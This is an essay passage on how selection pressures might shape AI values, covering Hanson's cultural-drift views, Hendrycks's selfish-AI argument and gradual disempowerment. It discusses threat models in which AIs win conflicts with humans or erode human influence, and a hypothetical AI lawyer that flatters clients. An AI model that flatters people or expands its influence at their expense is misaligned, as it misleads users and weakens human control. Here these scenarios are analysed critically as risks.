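Human variety also matters less for AI than for uploads. Sorting uploads could only select motives that some volunteer already had, but AI developers are not limited to those. Hanson has doubted that this greatly increases the danger of values drifting. He has argued that human culture is already flexible enough to support a very wide range of values, and that in the shorter run AIs would fill roles close to those people fill now. A role does constrain behaviour, since an AI lawyer that gossips about its clients will lose them, but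 it constrains much less what the lawyer would do if it no longer needed clients.

Programs trained on human writing pick up some human values, but by imitation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one woman's diary. It could reproduce her style and opinions convincingly, but asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one, whereas an upload of her would either remember or say that it didn't. An AI's decency might similarly be plausible in familiar situations but unreliable elsewhere.

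### Hanson on descendants and drift

Hanson has largely carried his forecast over to AI. In *AI is Acceleration*, a post published by April 2026, he treats AIs and ems together. Both can multiply very fast, so once AIs can replace nearly all human labour, wages should fall to what an AI needs to subsist, far below what a human needs. He advises people to insure against suddenly losing their jobs. He also repeats his old view that most of what worries people about AI would eventually happen without it.

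Hanson writes that descendants have always grown more capable than their living ancestors and have always changed their norms, whether or not the ancestors approved. He expects the same of AIs, which he regards as humanity's literal descendants, with many features taken from people. He thinks AIs will eventually win conflicts with humans, and that to prevent this people would need powers over their descendants that no ancestors have had.

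This is fair as history, but earlier descendants resembled their ancestors without anyone having to arrange it. A grandmother who dislikes her grandson's opinions can still expect him to need sleep and to be fond of somebody. In the same post, Hanson says that people have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious. If he is right, taking a parent's attitude towards AI means accepting an heir that may not feel anything.

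Hanson's main subject in recent years has been human culture. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a reader's summary of a talk he gave in 2024, sets out his reasoning. Competition between cultures does more than change within a culture to keep customs workable, just as evolution between species does more than evolution within a species. In the last few centuries, the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply. Famine and war also kill fewer people, so bad customs are less likely to destroy the societies that hold them.

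If a thousand isolated villages had different customs about marriage and children, a village whose custom left it without enough farmers would lose its land to its neighbours, and the custom would disappear. If the villages were so closely connected that they all adopted new customs together, a mistake would spread everywhere, and no village would be left to show that it was a mistake. Hanson said in the talk that "there's going to be hell to pay" for this process, which he calls cultural drift.

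Hanson's emphasis has changed since his 1994 essay, in which he predicted that selection would become fast again and told readers to get used to it. He now fears that selection on culture is too weak and would like machines to restore it. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, which he had published by 27 July 2026, he hopes that human-level AI or ems will arrive before the present civilisation falls. People resist letting capitalism run more of human life, but he thinks they might let it run the lives of AIs, and competition could then produce AI cultures that work.

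Hanson thinks this could go wrong if people love AIs so much that they protect them from capitalism, or fear them so much that they pass laws "slaving AI to human culture". He recommends thinking of them as neither "sacred nor Satanic". A reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out, and complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" for several different things. A culture that spreads, a program that makes money for its owner, and a way of life that leaves people with more grandchildren may have little in common. The objection is a good one because Hanson's hope for human culture depends on these roughly coinciding. The reader pointed to the low birth rates of modern capitalist societies as a sign that they don't.

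Hanson had a different remedy for human culture itself, which he set out in *The End of Culture*, a July 2026 post. It rejects social collapse and breaking the world into small isolated societies as solutions, and proposes instead to "replace accidental variation and selection of culture with deliberate steering". One reader objected that a company can choose its members, leaders and goals, but a modern society cannot easily decide who should steer, a problem Bostrom had also faced with his singleton.

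### Natural selection without uploads

Other authors have applied natural selection directly to AI. The best-known example is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks 2023). Natural selection requires individuals that differ, resemble their parents, and leave different numbers of offspring. AI systems can meet all three conditions because programs differ, developers build new versions from old ones, and firms run more copies of the programs that sell.

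Hendrycks and his co-authors repeated the case in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), arguing that selection often favours selfish traits. They call a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans, whether or not any program intends it. In one example, an AI helps people to build a more intelligent AI that is harder to understand. People may willingly choose the selfish version because it is a better product, even though they lose some control over it.

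Hendrycks draws on evolutionary biology, from Darwin to later work on the levels at which selection acts, while Hanson started from an economic model of inherited tastes. Both arguments go back to Darwin, so their resemblance is only weak evidence that one came from the other. Hendrycks's 2023 argument also does not depend on subsistence wages or volunteers.

### Developers, customers and breeding

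The most serious difficulty in applying Hanson's argument to AI is that developers choose and train an AI's dispositions, whereas nobody designs wild animals. Selection among uploads favors those most willing to be copied, but selection among AIs may instead depend on which programs customers use and what firms decide to train. In that case, farm animals are a better comparison than wild ones. Over thousands of years, farmers have bred docile cattle that give a lot of milk, and the roughly one billion cattle alive today remain under human control.

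Breeding still changes which traits become common, and not always in the way the breeder wants. Buyers chose dogs by what they could see, and they liked flat faces, so breeders produced pugs. Many pugs struggle to breathe, which nobody wanted.

Something similar could happen with AI lawyers. Suppose one program tells clients when their plans are foolish and another tells them their plans are excellent. If they start with equal numbers of clients and the flattering one grows 10 per cent faster each month, it will have nearly ten times as many as the other after two years. This could happen without either program wanting to be copied or either developer intending to mislead anyone.

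The developer of the frank program doesn't have to wait for that, because it can retrain the program to flatter after a few bad months. A single release can make the change that took 145 rounds of copying in the earlier example. This resembles Bostrom's scenario of uploads who edit themselves before competitors displace them, except that the firm does the editing. Developers do have a choice, but a firm that goes against its customers' tastes may go out of business.

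How far competition limits that freedom depends on the market. A firm with few rivals can survive losing some clients. A law against flattering legal advice would apply to every firm, and would be easier to enforce than Hanson's hypothetical wage laws because inspectors could buy the product and test it. Customers also change their minds when a bad contract leads to a court case. In trades where they can tell good work from bad, they may select for honesty. The danger is greatest where customers discover bad work late or never, or where they are themselves AIs.

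This makes the values of AI workers harder to predict than those of uploads. For uploads, Hanson could ask which living people would accept hard lives at low pay. For AI workers, the prediction depends on what buyers, developers and regulators want, which can vary widely.

### Losing influence without a revolt

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if AI never advanced suddenly or turned against them. They expect ordinary incentives to cause this, and think that preventing it would take new research, regulation and international coordination. In their conclusion, they say they are generalising work by Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) and Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) on how AI might affect particular parts of society. They don't mention Hanson or Bostrom there, although the worry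 is close to Bostrom's evolutionary whimper.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, explained the political part of its argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He regards liberal democracy as a historical exception. States needed educated, free citizens to compete in industry and war, so they had reason to treat them well. Once machines do the work and the fighting, citizens become "meddlesome parasites", and a government that keeps them powerful may fall behind one that doesn't. This can happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. Selection then acts on governments and firms, so training better dispositions into the machines would not stop it.

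Duvenaud also fears that culture will start to spread from machine to machine and stop serving people. Hanson expects much the same competition among AI cultures, but hopes for it. They also differ over what humans would lose. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what people value will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. This is a personal judgement, and his definition of the disaster includes a world in which everybody survives.

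*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, points out that scenarios of this kind assume technology keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. But people who are losing their jobs can still vote for some time, and can use their votes to tax or ban machines. They can also strike, riot or block data centres near their towns. Any of these could slow the progress that is supposed to disempower them. Duvenaud would presumably answer that countries where this happens lose to countries where it doesn't. That requires the countries to be serious rivals, and requires that at least one of them prevents its unemployed citizens from resisting.
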